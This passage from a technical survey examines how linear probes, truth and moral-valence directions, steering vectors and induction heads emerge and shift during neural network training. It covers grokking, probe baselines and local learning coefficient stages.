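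By epoch 14,000 a direction for this concept exists, but there is no reason to expect the old probe to point along it. The old probe would probably still score near chance, while a refitted probe would do very well. For any concept that appears late, a low cosine between the old and refitted probes does not mean that a direction has turned.

A probe fitted at epoch 9,400 is more likely to keep working. The circuit is largely in place by then, so the probe might still rank examples correctly through the jump in test accuracy. Its threshold is more likely to fail than its ranking, because the sharp fall in the weights could change the scale of the activations. If this is right, old probes are most likely to fail during circuit formation, thousands of epochs before test accuracy starts to rise.

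Restricted and excluded loss depend only on the network's outputs, so they cannot test the prediction. If an internal direction turned and the output weights turned with it, neither measure would change. Smooth progress on these measures is therefore not evidence that the circuit's directions stay fixed.

### Measuring representations during the delay

Refitted probes show what becomes linearly readable from the activations before test accuracy jumps. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split networks into an encoder, which produces the final activations, and a readout, the last linear layer, which turns them into answers. They studied modular addition, combinations of permutations, and a task in which three of 40 inputs determine the answer. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regularised linear probe to the encoder's activations and compared its accuracy with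 the model's own.

The encoder improved gradually before grokking, but the readout was biased towards the training examples. The readout is a set of linear classifiers, one for each answer, which training keeps updating. Refitting a probe is therefore not enough if the probe overfits the examples it is fitted to. Chou and colleagues also found that one reported case of grokking, on images of handwritten digits, came from an unusual training setup that first made the encoder worse.

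Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested whether the features have to form before the network can generalise. The task was addition modulo 97. Howe added a second training loss that pulled together the activations of pairs in the same group, and varied how the pairs were grouped. A further control had no groups but reproduced the growth in weight size that the extra loss had caused. Each run had 50,000 epochs to reach 95% test accuracy.

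| Training condition | Runs that generalised | Earliest epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Pairs with the same sum grouped | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Pairs with the same difference grouped | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | none |
| No groups, matched weight size | 0 of 15 | none |

Grouping by difference is wrong for an addition task, but a − b uses the same sines and cosines as a + b. Random groups can only be memorised, and they blocked generalisation entirely. A third wrong grouping, by the size of the numbers, is easy to learn but hard to express in periodic features. Only one of 15 runs with it generalised in Howe's companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026). Together, the experiments are good evidence that generalisation on this task depends on forming the right kind of features.

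However, eight of the 30 runs that used the correct groups failed to generalise, compared with none of the ten ordinary runs. Howe traced the failures to a side effect of the extra loss, which doubled or tripled the size of the weights. All ten runs with the weights held at a fixed total size generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed.

With the correct groups, held-out pairs with the same sum began to cluster thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. Howe reports that structure appeared before the jump in all 51 runs that generalised, out of 95. The criterion was lenient, because a run passed if either of two measures had crossed a modest threshold at any earlier checkpoint.

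Howe also compared each checkpoint's activations with the final ones using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score. Like the clustering and Fourier measures, this score ignores rotations of the whole space. A run could therefore seem to approach its final representation steadily while the directions an old probe relies on kept rotating.

### When decodability was there from the start

A linear probe can also score highly before the jump even if the network has learned nothing. In Nanda and colleagues' network, each of the 113 numbers has a 128-dimensional embedding. In 128 dimensions, 113 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of the numbers perfectly before training begins. Only a test on held-out numbers or pairs can show that the network has learned something.

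In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) trained an encoder-decoder transformer to compute one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The model read and wrote numbers as base-8 digits. An earlier version of the paper reported that a probe could tell odd numbers from even ones with 99.7% accuracy by training step 2,000, when only 38% of the model's answers were correct. It concluded that the encoder had learned the arithmetic long before the decoder could use it.

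The revised version adds two baselines, the raw input digits and an untrained encoder with random weights. In base 8, the last digit alone determines whether a number is odd or even, so decoding parity requires no learning. The remainder after division by 16 depends on the last two digits and is just as easy to decode from the baselines. The first digit of the answer is harder to predict because it combines information from several positions.

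| Activations or input | Remainder mod 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input digits | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The model generalised near step 44,000. The last column therefore shows real learning before and after the jump, but much less than the original probe suggested.

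A further experiment froze the encoder at several checkpoints and trained a new decoder on each for 1,000 steps. Accuracy was 30% with the encoder from step 2,000, 33% from step 10,000, 60% from step 50,000 and 93% from step 200,000. The experiment used only one seed and widely spaced checkpoints, but the results fit gradual improvement in the encoder better than the original claim that the encoder was ready early.

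### A rule that a language model learns and then loses

A sudden change in behaviour can also be a drop in accuracy. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained language models with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested them on openings such as "Sue cried because". The correct next word is "she", but "he" is more common in the text overall. In one run, accuracy reached 94% by step 925 and was close to zero by step 3,500. The same model still answered correctly after boys' names, and the training data still contained examples of pronouns matching names.

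Li and Sreedhar call this natural ungrokking because it happens within one run on an unchanged source of data. In both runs where they could measure it reliably, the model's average preference for "she" over "he" crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse. The rule also collapsed in the smaller Pythia models, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more. Models of the same size kept the rule when trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories where the rule has much more support.

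Li and Sreedhar also measured how well a simple classifier could decode the name's gender at the position where the model predicts the pronoun. They refitted the classifier at every checkpoint, and its only parameters were the average activations for each gender. On TinyStories its accuracy was about 94% from step 500 onward. On web text it peaked at 74% around step 175, before the rule emerged, then stayed between 50% and 64% while the rule worked, ending at 56%.

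They interpret the low final score as a loss of gender information at that position. The evidence that the loss happened at the collapse itself is weaker, because the score was already low when the model was answering correctly. They acknowledge that the classifier may have missed a real but low-variance gender direction. The TinyStories models did have a usable gender direction, since removing a single direction from their last layer took away most of the preference for "she". In the collapsed web models, no direction fitted in the same way had much effect. A frozen gender probe fitted on web text at step 925 would therefore have picked up little gender information even before the rule failed.

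### Smooth growth during language pretraining

Larger language models also represent numbers with periodic features, but these features do not necessarily appear in a jump. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They tracked two measurements for the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token. Fourier power measures how strongly the embeddings repeat with a given period, such as every 10 numbers. Refitted probes measure whether the remainder after division by that period is linearly decodable. For a period of 10, the remainder is the number's last digit.

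Both measurements rose smoothly throughout pretraining for periods of 2, 5 and 10, without a phase transition. By the end, the last-digit probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The probes were tested on numbers left out of their training, which avoids the problem of fitting arbitrary labels.

Fourier power alone would have been misleading. An older type of network, the LSTM, developed even more of it at period 10 on the same data, yet its probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues prove that periodic power is necessary for this kind of probe but not sufficient. One of their examples gives every number n a single coordinate:

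e(n) = 5·(last digit of n) + B·(n without its last digit)

The number 47, for example, is placed on a line at 5·7 + B·4. With B = 0.03, the numbers form ten separate clusters by last digit, and a linear classifier identifies the last digit of nearly all of them correctly. With B = 31, the last digits repeat in order along the line, and no linear classifier can exceed 10.9% accuracy. The Fourier power at period 10 is identical in both cases, so growth in a Fourier measure is not enough to show growth in a usable concept direction without a held-out probe.

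When the same architecture was trained only on addition, with each number up to 999 as a single token, one of two seeds using the AdamW optimiser grokked after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. The other never generalised, and its training accuracy never reached 100%. Even in the seed that grokked, probes could not read remainders from the embeddings, so addition accuracy jumped without the features that emerged from web text. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into several tokens, test accuracy rose smoothly to nearly 100%, and probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfect.

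### Why varied data might remove the jump

Fu and colleagues suggest that language pretraining avoids grokking because the model keeps seeing new examples instead of memorising a fixed set. The addition runs fit this explanation. With three-digit tokens there are only 500,500 sums, and the model saw each about 1,000 times. With nine-digit numbers there are too many possible sums for many to repeat, so the model gains little from memorising them and has no large memorised solution to clean up later.

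The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because splitting long numbers into three-digit tokens also turns each output token into a sum modulo 1,000, which encourages periodic features. Gomezjurado's experiments test the effect more cleanly, because they vary the number of training integers while keeping the task and base the same.

| Distinct training integers, from 1 to 10,000 | Steps to 90% accuracy |
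|---|---|
| 1,000 | not reached by 58,000 |
| 2,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 |

Each row is a single seed, but the trend is large. More data shortened the delay by a factor of at least 14.

Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training. Adding data can therefore remove the delay between memorising and generalising without making the transition gradual.

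The smooth curves in language pretraining could be averages of many small jumps, if a model learns from different sources of information at different times and learns some numbers before others. Fu and colleagues found that the last-digit probe depends on several sources of information in the text. Its score was 41 when the model could see only one preceding token, 72 with windows of 64 tokens, and 85 with the full context. Separate curves for individual numbers or contexts would help test whether the average hides such jumps.

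## Truth and moral valence: directions that appear partway through training

In modular addition, the network memorises its training answers long before it has the features a useful probe would read. Similarly, a language model can memorise that Paris is the capital of France before it has any direction that separates true statements from false ones. If a truth probe fitted at that stage later fails, the failure is not evidence that a truth direction rotated, because there was none when the probe was fitted.

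### Why a model would represent truth at all

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that false statements cluster in text. They checked this on news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each mentioned event really happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that recognises one false statement can therefore better predict the next statement.

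The simplified training data consist of four-token sequences: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". A hidden variable T equals 1 with probability ρ, in which case both attributes are correct. Otherwise T equals 0 and both are random. T does not appear in the sequence, but a model that has learned the facts can infer it from the first pair.

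A model that ignores T has to hedge on the last attribute. When there are many possible attributes, using T lowers the average loss on that token by the binary entropy of ρ:

H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999, so a model gains little from representing truth if nearly all the text is true.

### How a mismatch becomes a direction

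Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a transformer with one layer, in which attention simply averages over the tokens so far. Each token has an input direction e and an output direction u, all at right angles to one another. The model predicts a token by how far the activation points along that token's u. Let g(x) be the correct attribute of subject x, and let s be the subject to which attribute y really belongs. In the trained network, the opening pair adds this vector to the activation, up to a constant factor from the averaging:

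ζ(x, y) = −α₁·e(x) + α₂·e(s) + β₁·u(g(x)) − β₂·u(y)

All four coefficients are positive. For "France Paris", s is France and g(x) is Paris, so the two input terms offset each other, as do the two output terms. If the coefficients are equal, the whole vector is zero. For "France Rome", the four terms involve France, Italy, Paris and Rome, and nothing cancels. The squared length of ζ is therefore smaller for a true pair than for a false one, by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

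A linear probe cannot detect a difference in length before normalisation. At that stage, the activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore add up to the same vector as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Any linear probe gives the two true pairs the same total score as the two false ones, so it cannot put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

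Normalisation, which divides each activation by its length, removes the obstacle. Suppose all four coefficients are 1. At the attribute token, the activation is the token's own vector, plus a fixed vector of length 1 that marks the position, plus half of ζ. The activation's length is √2 for a true pair and √3 for a false one. After normalisation, the component along the position vector is 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false pairs, and a probe that reads only this component can separate them perfectly.

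In this example the truth direction is the position vector, which is set before training starts and stays fixed. Truth becomes decodable when training makes true and false pairs differ along that direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove three results about this network:

- With the weights described above, no linear probe at the attribute token can separate true from false pairs without normalisation, but one can with it.
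- After a true opening pair, the correct final attribute scores higher than every other candidate. After a false one, it only ties for the lead. Following "France Rome Japan", for instance, Tokyo and Paris get the same score, so the model is less confident.
- In a simplified version without position vectors, three large gradient steps from zero weights are enough to produce this structure, up to small errors. Two steps on predicting the opening attribute store the facts, and one step on predicting the final attribute adds the terms that let a true pair cancel.

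The last result explains why memorisation comes first. When the network has stored all the facts but nothing else, ζ contains just the term β₁·u(g(x)), which has the same length whether the pair is true or false. At that stage, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones, even after normalisation.

### A sudden onset in small models

The researchers then trained a one-layer transformer with all weights trainable, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. Throughout training, they fitted logistic-regression probes on a balanced set to classify sequences as true or false. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but the truth encoding emerged abruptly after around 7,500 batches, or about a million sequences. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute after a false opening pair. As the theory predicts, the probes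 worked only on normalised activations.

A higher ρ delayed the onset, which is consistent with the smaller gain from representing truth. Truth still became decodable at ρ = 0.999, but not at ρ = 1, where the training data contains no false sequences and the model can learn to ignore the opening pair.

This is a jump in decodability. The researchers refitted their probes as training went on and did not report the angles between them, so the experiment does not measure rotation.

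The position of the probe also matters, because a probe at the wrong token could miss a truth direction that already exists elsewhere. In four of five runs with three-layer models, the model computed truth at the first attribute and then copied it to the second subject. One-layer models can compute it directly at the second subject and leave the attribute token uninformative.

The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on pairs of factual sentences that were either both true or both false. In a one-layer model, however, probe accuracy rose early, dipped and then rose again. Comparing the directions of the probes from before and after the dip would be useful, because the early accuracy may depend on a different cue from the later accuracy.

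### A gradual onset in a pretrained model

Larger models show some of the behaviour this theory predicts. In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference-of-means truth direction to the activations tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences.

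The timing differed in Pythia 6.9B, an openly released model with saved checkpoints. Ravfogel and colleagues gave it facts that followed either true or false statements and refitted a probe to detect whether the preceding statements were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
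| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Both columns rise together, with no long delay between learning facts and representing truth. About a third of the total rise in AUROC falls between steps 1,000 and 3,000, possibly as a jump, and the rest is spread over the next 140,000 steps. The researchers also found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia, where truth becomes easier to decode over many layers. The toy model therefore shows one way a truth direction can form, but Pythia's probably formed differently.

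Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the rise is gradual because a pretrained model is continually exposed to new facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence consistent with this. For relations such as country to largest city, the study tested whether a single linear map could take a model from subject to object. Such maps worked reliably in OLMo 7B once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, and in OLMo 1B after about 4,000. These thresholds held at early and late checkpoints alike, so the maps' success depended on how often the facts had appeared in training rather than on how far training had progressed.

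These maps are not truth directions, but if a truth probe depends on stored facts, it should start to work on common facts before rare ones. The smooth average could then hide many sharp onsets, as with the last-digit probes.

### Moral words before moral meaning

A probe fitted too early can also score well. Reblitz-Richardson refitted probes at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, every 1,000 steps from step 0 to 36,000. The onset is the earliest checkpoint where probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70. The table compares the onset with the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words occur.

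| What the probe distinguishes | Words alone | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The third test, called compositional, uses 200 pairs of sentences that describe the same action but differ in motive, target, consequence or role. For example, "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" becomes morally wrong when "humiliate" replaces "protect". The test's onset ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four random splits of the data.

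The easier a dataset is to classify from its words alone, the earlier its onset. The order of the onsets is therefore weak evidence that the model learns moral words first and moral meaning later, since an easier dataset would cross 0.70 sooner anyway. Reblitz-Richardson makes this point too, and relies instead on a test with held-out constructions. The probe trains on three of the four kinds of pair, for example motive, target and consequence, and then classifies the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words. In the finished model, the probe scored 0.848 on average, while a classifier that sees only the words scored 0.598.

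This rules out a probe that only memorised its training words, but does not fully rule out one that detects pleasant and unpleasant words in general. The word-only classifier has no information about words it has not seen, whereas a language model represents "humiliate" and "hurt" as similar, so a probe could transfer from one to the other without combining the meanings of words in a sentence. Some pairs count against this explanation. For example, giving the last loaf to a "hungry" stranger is better than giving it to a "wealthy" one, although "hungry" is the less pleasant word, and the probe scored at least 0.80 on every held-out construction. A baseline built from averaged word vectors would be a stricter test.

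Accuracy on held-out constructions rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.67 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, where it levelled off. It passed 0.70 by step 3,000, earlier than the onset of 5,000 in the table, so the estimated onset depends on the test. On either measure, the rise took several thousand steps. Accuracy rose much faster for the single-word probes, within one or two checkpoints of their onset.

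A single-word probe fitted at step 1,000 and kept as a detector of immoral content would have looked adequate, with an accuracy of about 0.75 on its own test set. But a probe trained on the compositional pairs at the same checkpoint still scored below 0.60. Probes could read little from the model at that point beyond individual words, so the single-word probe would have learned to detect those words. It might keep recognising "betrayed" for the rest of training and still fail on "She lied to her parents to humiliate her younger brother", even after the model had come to represent the moral difference between the sentences in each compositional pair.

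Nobody has run this experiment with a frozen probe, but other work shows how easily probes pick up words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes identified a word's dictionary form with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the early layers of English models. The probes had almost no selectivity, meaning they did hardly better on the real labels than on arbitrary ones.

A low cosine similarity between the early word probe and a later probe for moral meaning would not mean that a direction had rotated either, because the two probes detect different things. Reblitz-Richardson's accuracies all come from refitted probes, so they show when each distinction appeared, but not whether its direction rotated afterwards.

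### Fragility after accuracy levels off

Once a refitted probe scores 0.95, its accuracy can reveal little about later changes. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that pushed a trained probe's accuracy below 0.60:

σ* = the smallest σ for which accuracy on x + σ·(random normal noise) is below 0.60

A low σ* means the representation is fragile. For the single-word moral probe, accuracy barely changed between steps 4,000 and 36,000, from 0.94 to 0.95, while the average σ* fell from 18.3 to 4.7. This looked like a change in the representation that didn't show up in the accuracy.

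Most of the change was in the scale of the activations. Suppose two classes each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart along the probe's direction. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, a probe with its threshold halfway between them has an accuracy of Φ(2/√(1 + σ²)), which falls to 0.60 at σ* = 7.8. Moving the centres to 8 apart makes the classes easier to separate and raises σ* to 15.8. Doubling every activation instead leaves the classes no easier to separate, but still raises σ* to 15.7. A rise in σ* therefore doesn't show whether the classes have become easier to separate or the activations have only grown larger.

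When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size at every checkpoint, σ* was nearly flat (13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000), and most of the apparent late change in the moral representation disappeared. How much a concept direction can turn before an old probe fails depends on how well separated the classes are, so the flat curve suggests that this tolerance was also fairly stable. The change in activation scale could still make a frozen probe's threshold wrong.

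In another setting, fragility differed between models with nearly the same probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the checkpoint from step 1,000 on stories with a moral, on plain statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated prose. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three cases. After correction for scale, σ* was 1.37 for the model trained on plain statements, 1.75 for stories and 1.87 for unrelated prose. The difference between plain statements and stories is only just distinguishable from zero.

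### Representing a concept and steering with it

Steering means adding a concept direction to a model's activations while it writes, so that its output expresses the concept more strongly. Unlike a probe, steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Either method can succeed where the other fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B contained information about five families of facts in a form that was not aligned with the model's output, and steering there had no effect. In contrast, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that some vectors made models perform a task with over 90% accuracy, although the models' own output weights could not decode the task's answers from the activations.

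A direction can also become important to behaviour gradually. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks and found a phase change as the model formed an ordered representation of the number of characters in a line. Removing this representation from the activations had no effect early in training, but did more damage as the representation approached its final shape.

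She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, looked for when steering starts to work in CrystalCoder, a model with about seven billion parameters. They took checkpoints 15,000 steps apart, lightly fine-tuned each on dialogues so it could respond sensibly, and extracted a direction for each of six emotions. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in the steered outputs. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and only weakly.

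The model could express anger when prompted well before steering worked, so She and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a concept before anyone can steer it. Their evidence that this earlier representation was *linear* is weaker. Before 48% of training, the extracted anger direction hardly matched the activations and resembled noise, and it matched strongly in the higher layers only after 68%. A usable direction and successful steering may therefore have appeared at about the same time. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also links the two, reporting that steering worked better across several model families for concepts whose examples were easier to separate.

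She and colleagues measured cosines between the directions at different checkpoints, and these fell suddenly near the point where steering began to work. The directions may have rotated, but the extraction method could produce the same drop without a rotation. It subtracts the activations of paired prompts and takes the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. Suppose the differences vary by 1.0 along a direction related to the prompts' wording and by 0.9 along anger. The first component then lies along the wording direction. If the variance along anger grows to 1.1, the first component switches to anger, a turn of 90 degrees, although neither direction has moved. Such switches are likely when the first component explains only about as much variance as the next few, as it did early in CrystalCoder's training.

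The late onset may also depend on how strongly the researchers steered. They multiplied every direction by the same factor at all checkpoints, but a vector of fixed length has less effect when activations are larger. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, scaled theirs to the average length of the activations:

h ← h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation, v the concept direction, μ the average activation length in the model being steered, and c a fixed coefficient. They extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) from OLMo-3 7B. Steering worked from 0.22% of the way through pretraining, roughly when the model could first write the coherent text that the method requires. The steering effect for evil levelled off early, while humour was barely steerable by the end.

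The two studies differ in model, concepts, extraction method and scaling, so comparing them does not show which difference matters most. But the early success in OLMo-3 makes it hard to treat 68% as the general point in training when steering becomes possible.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured more directly how far the directions turned. The earliest usable directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, or an angle of about 73 degrees, and the cosine then rose steadily. Neighbouring checkpoints stayed similar throughout, and the largest changes came early, so the directions drifted and gradually settled. The true turn may be smaller, because each checkpoint generated its own example texts and the texts changed along with the model.

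Even the early directions could steer the finished, instruction-tuned model, though later ones generally worked better. Results were similar in Apertus 8B, except that early directions for evil had almost no effect on its instruction-tuned version. When an early direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the final one, 30% of the added vector's length still lies along the final direction. An old direction can therefore still steer the model after the concept's direction has turned a lot, just as an old probe can remain accurate when its classes are far apart.

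## Induction heads in a small language model: finding stages from the loss landscape

Developmental interpretability studies a model's internal structure through the way it forms. Researchers can look for stages in the training run as a whole, then work out what changed in each, without first choosing a concept such as truth or anger and following it through training to see when it becomes readable. If concept directions also changed at these stages, people who maintain probes could use the stages to decide when to check them.

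The best-known case is a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained it on part of the Pile, a large public text collection, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Its layers contain only attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The team chose this design because earlier researchers had found induction heads in such models.

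### How an induction head continues a pattern

Take the text "Aunt Clara waved, and then Aunt". A good guess for the next token is "Clara", even if the model has never met this family before. Two attention heads in successive layers are enough to make that guess:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends, at every position, to the token just before. At "Clara" it adds a vector to the residual stream that stands for "the previous token was Aunt".
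2. An induction head in the second layer, at the second "Aunt", attends to positions that carry this vector. That leads it to the first "Clara", and it raises the score of "Clara" as the next token.

The general pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B], for any tokens A and B. Researchers usually test for it with a random sequence repeated twice, because memorised phrases don't help predict it. The prefix-matching score, or induction score, is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token.

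The circuit needs new directions in the residual stream to represent the previous token. The second head has to read from the directions the first head writes to, so the two heads must line up during training.

### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues found their stages with the LLC, the quantity that rose whenever the toy network moved from one polygon to the next. It describes the loss landscape around one setting of the weights, w\*. Take all nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero,

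V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that matters much less. If we ignore the logarithm, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. With only two weights, the LLC is easy to work out by hand.

| Loss near the minimum | Region of low loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc with an area proportional to ε | 1 |
| w₁² | strip with a width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
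| w₁⁴ | strip with a width proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| 0 everywhere | does not shrink | 0 |

As in the toy network, the LLC is lower when the weights have more freedom to move. The matrix of second derivatives, a more common measure of curvature, is zero for the last two rows, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a real transformer, so researchers estimate the LLC from random samples:

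λ̂ = nβ · (E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w\*))

The average loss over n training examples is ℓₙ, and β is a constant. The expectation E runs over weights drawn near w\* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²)

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps the samples close to w\*. The sampler takes many small gradient steps with added noise and averages the loss over those steps. The estimate agrees with the second row of the table in a simple case. If the loss is w₁² and γ is negligible, w₁ has variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2.

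Strictly, the theory applies at a minimum of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint is not one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when γ was large enough. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trust the ordering of the estimates more than their values.

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages by smoothing the LLC curve and finding plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time is close to zero. Each plateau marks a boundary between stages. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where the probability of a solution depends mainly on n·ℓ + λ·log n, with n the number of examples, ℓ the loss and λ the LLC. The lower this value, the more probable the solution. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 lower than solution B but an LLC 10 higher. B is then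 favoured up to about 9,100 examples and A afterwards. A plateau would correspond to a period when one solution dominates. Gradient descent need not follow this pattern. The toy network, for example, did not make the expected move from pentagon to hexagon.

### Five stages in one training run

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | the model predicts from the current token alone (bigrams) |
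| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | it learns common sequences of three or four tokens (n-grams) and starts to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads form |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | none found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best that bigrams allow (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss). During LM4 the model also became better at using long contexts, so its loss late in a text fell relative to its loss near the start. Other random seeds gave similar stages. The LLC fell during LM3, which would mean the model became simpler while building a new circuit. Hoogland and colleagues cannot fully explain this.

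They drew the stage boundaries first, then looked for changes that coincided with the stages. A match found this way is weaker evidence than one predicted beforehand, though induction heads were an obvious thing to look for in this model.

The stage before the circuit forms may matter most for concept directions. In LM2, the heads that would later make up the circuit began to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. Some of this alignment therefore came thousands of steps before the induction heads formed. However, the measurement compares the weights of two heads within one checkpoint, so the shared part could itself have been rotating between checkpoints.

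One stage can also contain several separate events. Wang and colleagues refined the LLC by sampling only the weights of one attention head while holding the rest fixed, and by measuring the loss on a chosen kind of text. At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on the general training text. On computer code, one head had a clearly higher LLC, which peaked several thousand steps after the other's.

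To check this, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average, leaving only the other head working. The model's gain from long contexts then appeared at different times depending on which head was left, and these times matched the two peaks. Both changes fall within stage LM4, so a maintainer who knew only the stage boundaries would treat them as one change, even though they are thousands of steps apart.

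Some heads kept changing during LM5, although that stage looks quiet. Wang and colleagues followed a bracket-matching head that, during LM4, depended on certain first-layer heads even for simple, unnested brackets. By the end of LM5, that dependence had become small. One of those first-layer heads also handled different token sequences at step 50,000 than at step 8,500.

### When induction heads form

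In larger models, the timing depends mostly on how much text the model gets per training step. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size and context length of small GPT-2-style models, added six Pythia models and fitted

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of steps before induction heads start to form, B is the number of sequences per batch, and C is the number of tokens per sequence. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Across runs, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986.

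Pythia used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per training step, for which the formula gives roughly step 400, a little early. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured five Pythia training runs with 70 to 410 million parameters and found an induction score of 0.019 at step 512 and 0.93 at step 1,000. No checkpoint was saved between those steps, so the rise could have taken nearly 500 steps or only a few.

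The previous-token score was already 0.37 at step 512, about ten times its baseline. Howe found the same order in OLMo and OLMo-2. These models could therefore have a direction for the previous token before they can continue a repeated pattern.

Howe also trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability to continue repeated patterns appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token score crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the runs crossed it almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss predicted the order just as well, but the runs crossed it a median of only 50 steps before the ability appeared.

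The early signal can give false alarms. In a second artificial language, where knowing the previous token is useful in itself, the score crossed the threshold in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. Combining the score with an early sign of copying behaviour removed these false alarms. Someone training a model could use such a rule to schedule a probe check before the induction heads form, if their formation is what breaks the probe.

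### Changes hidden in the average

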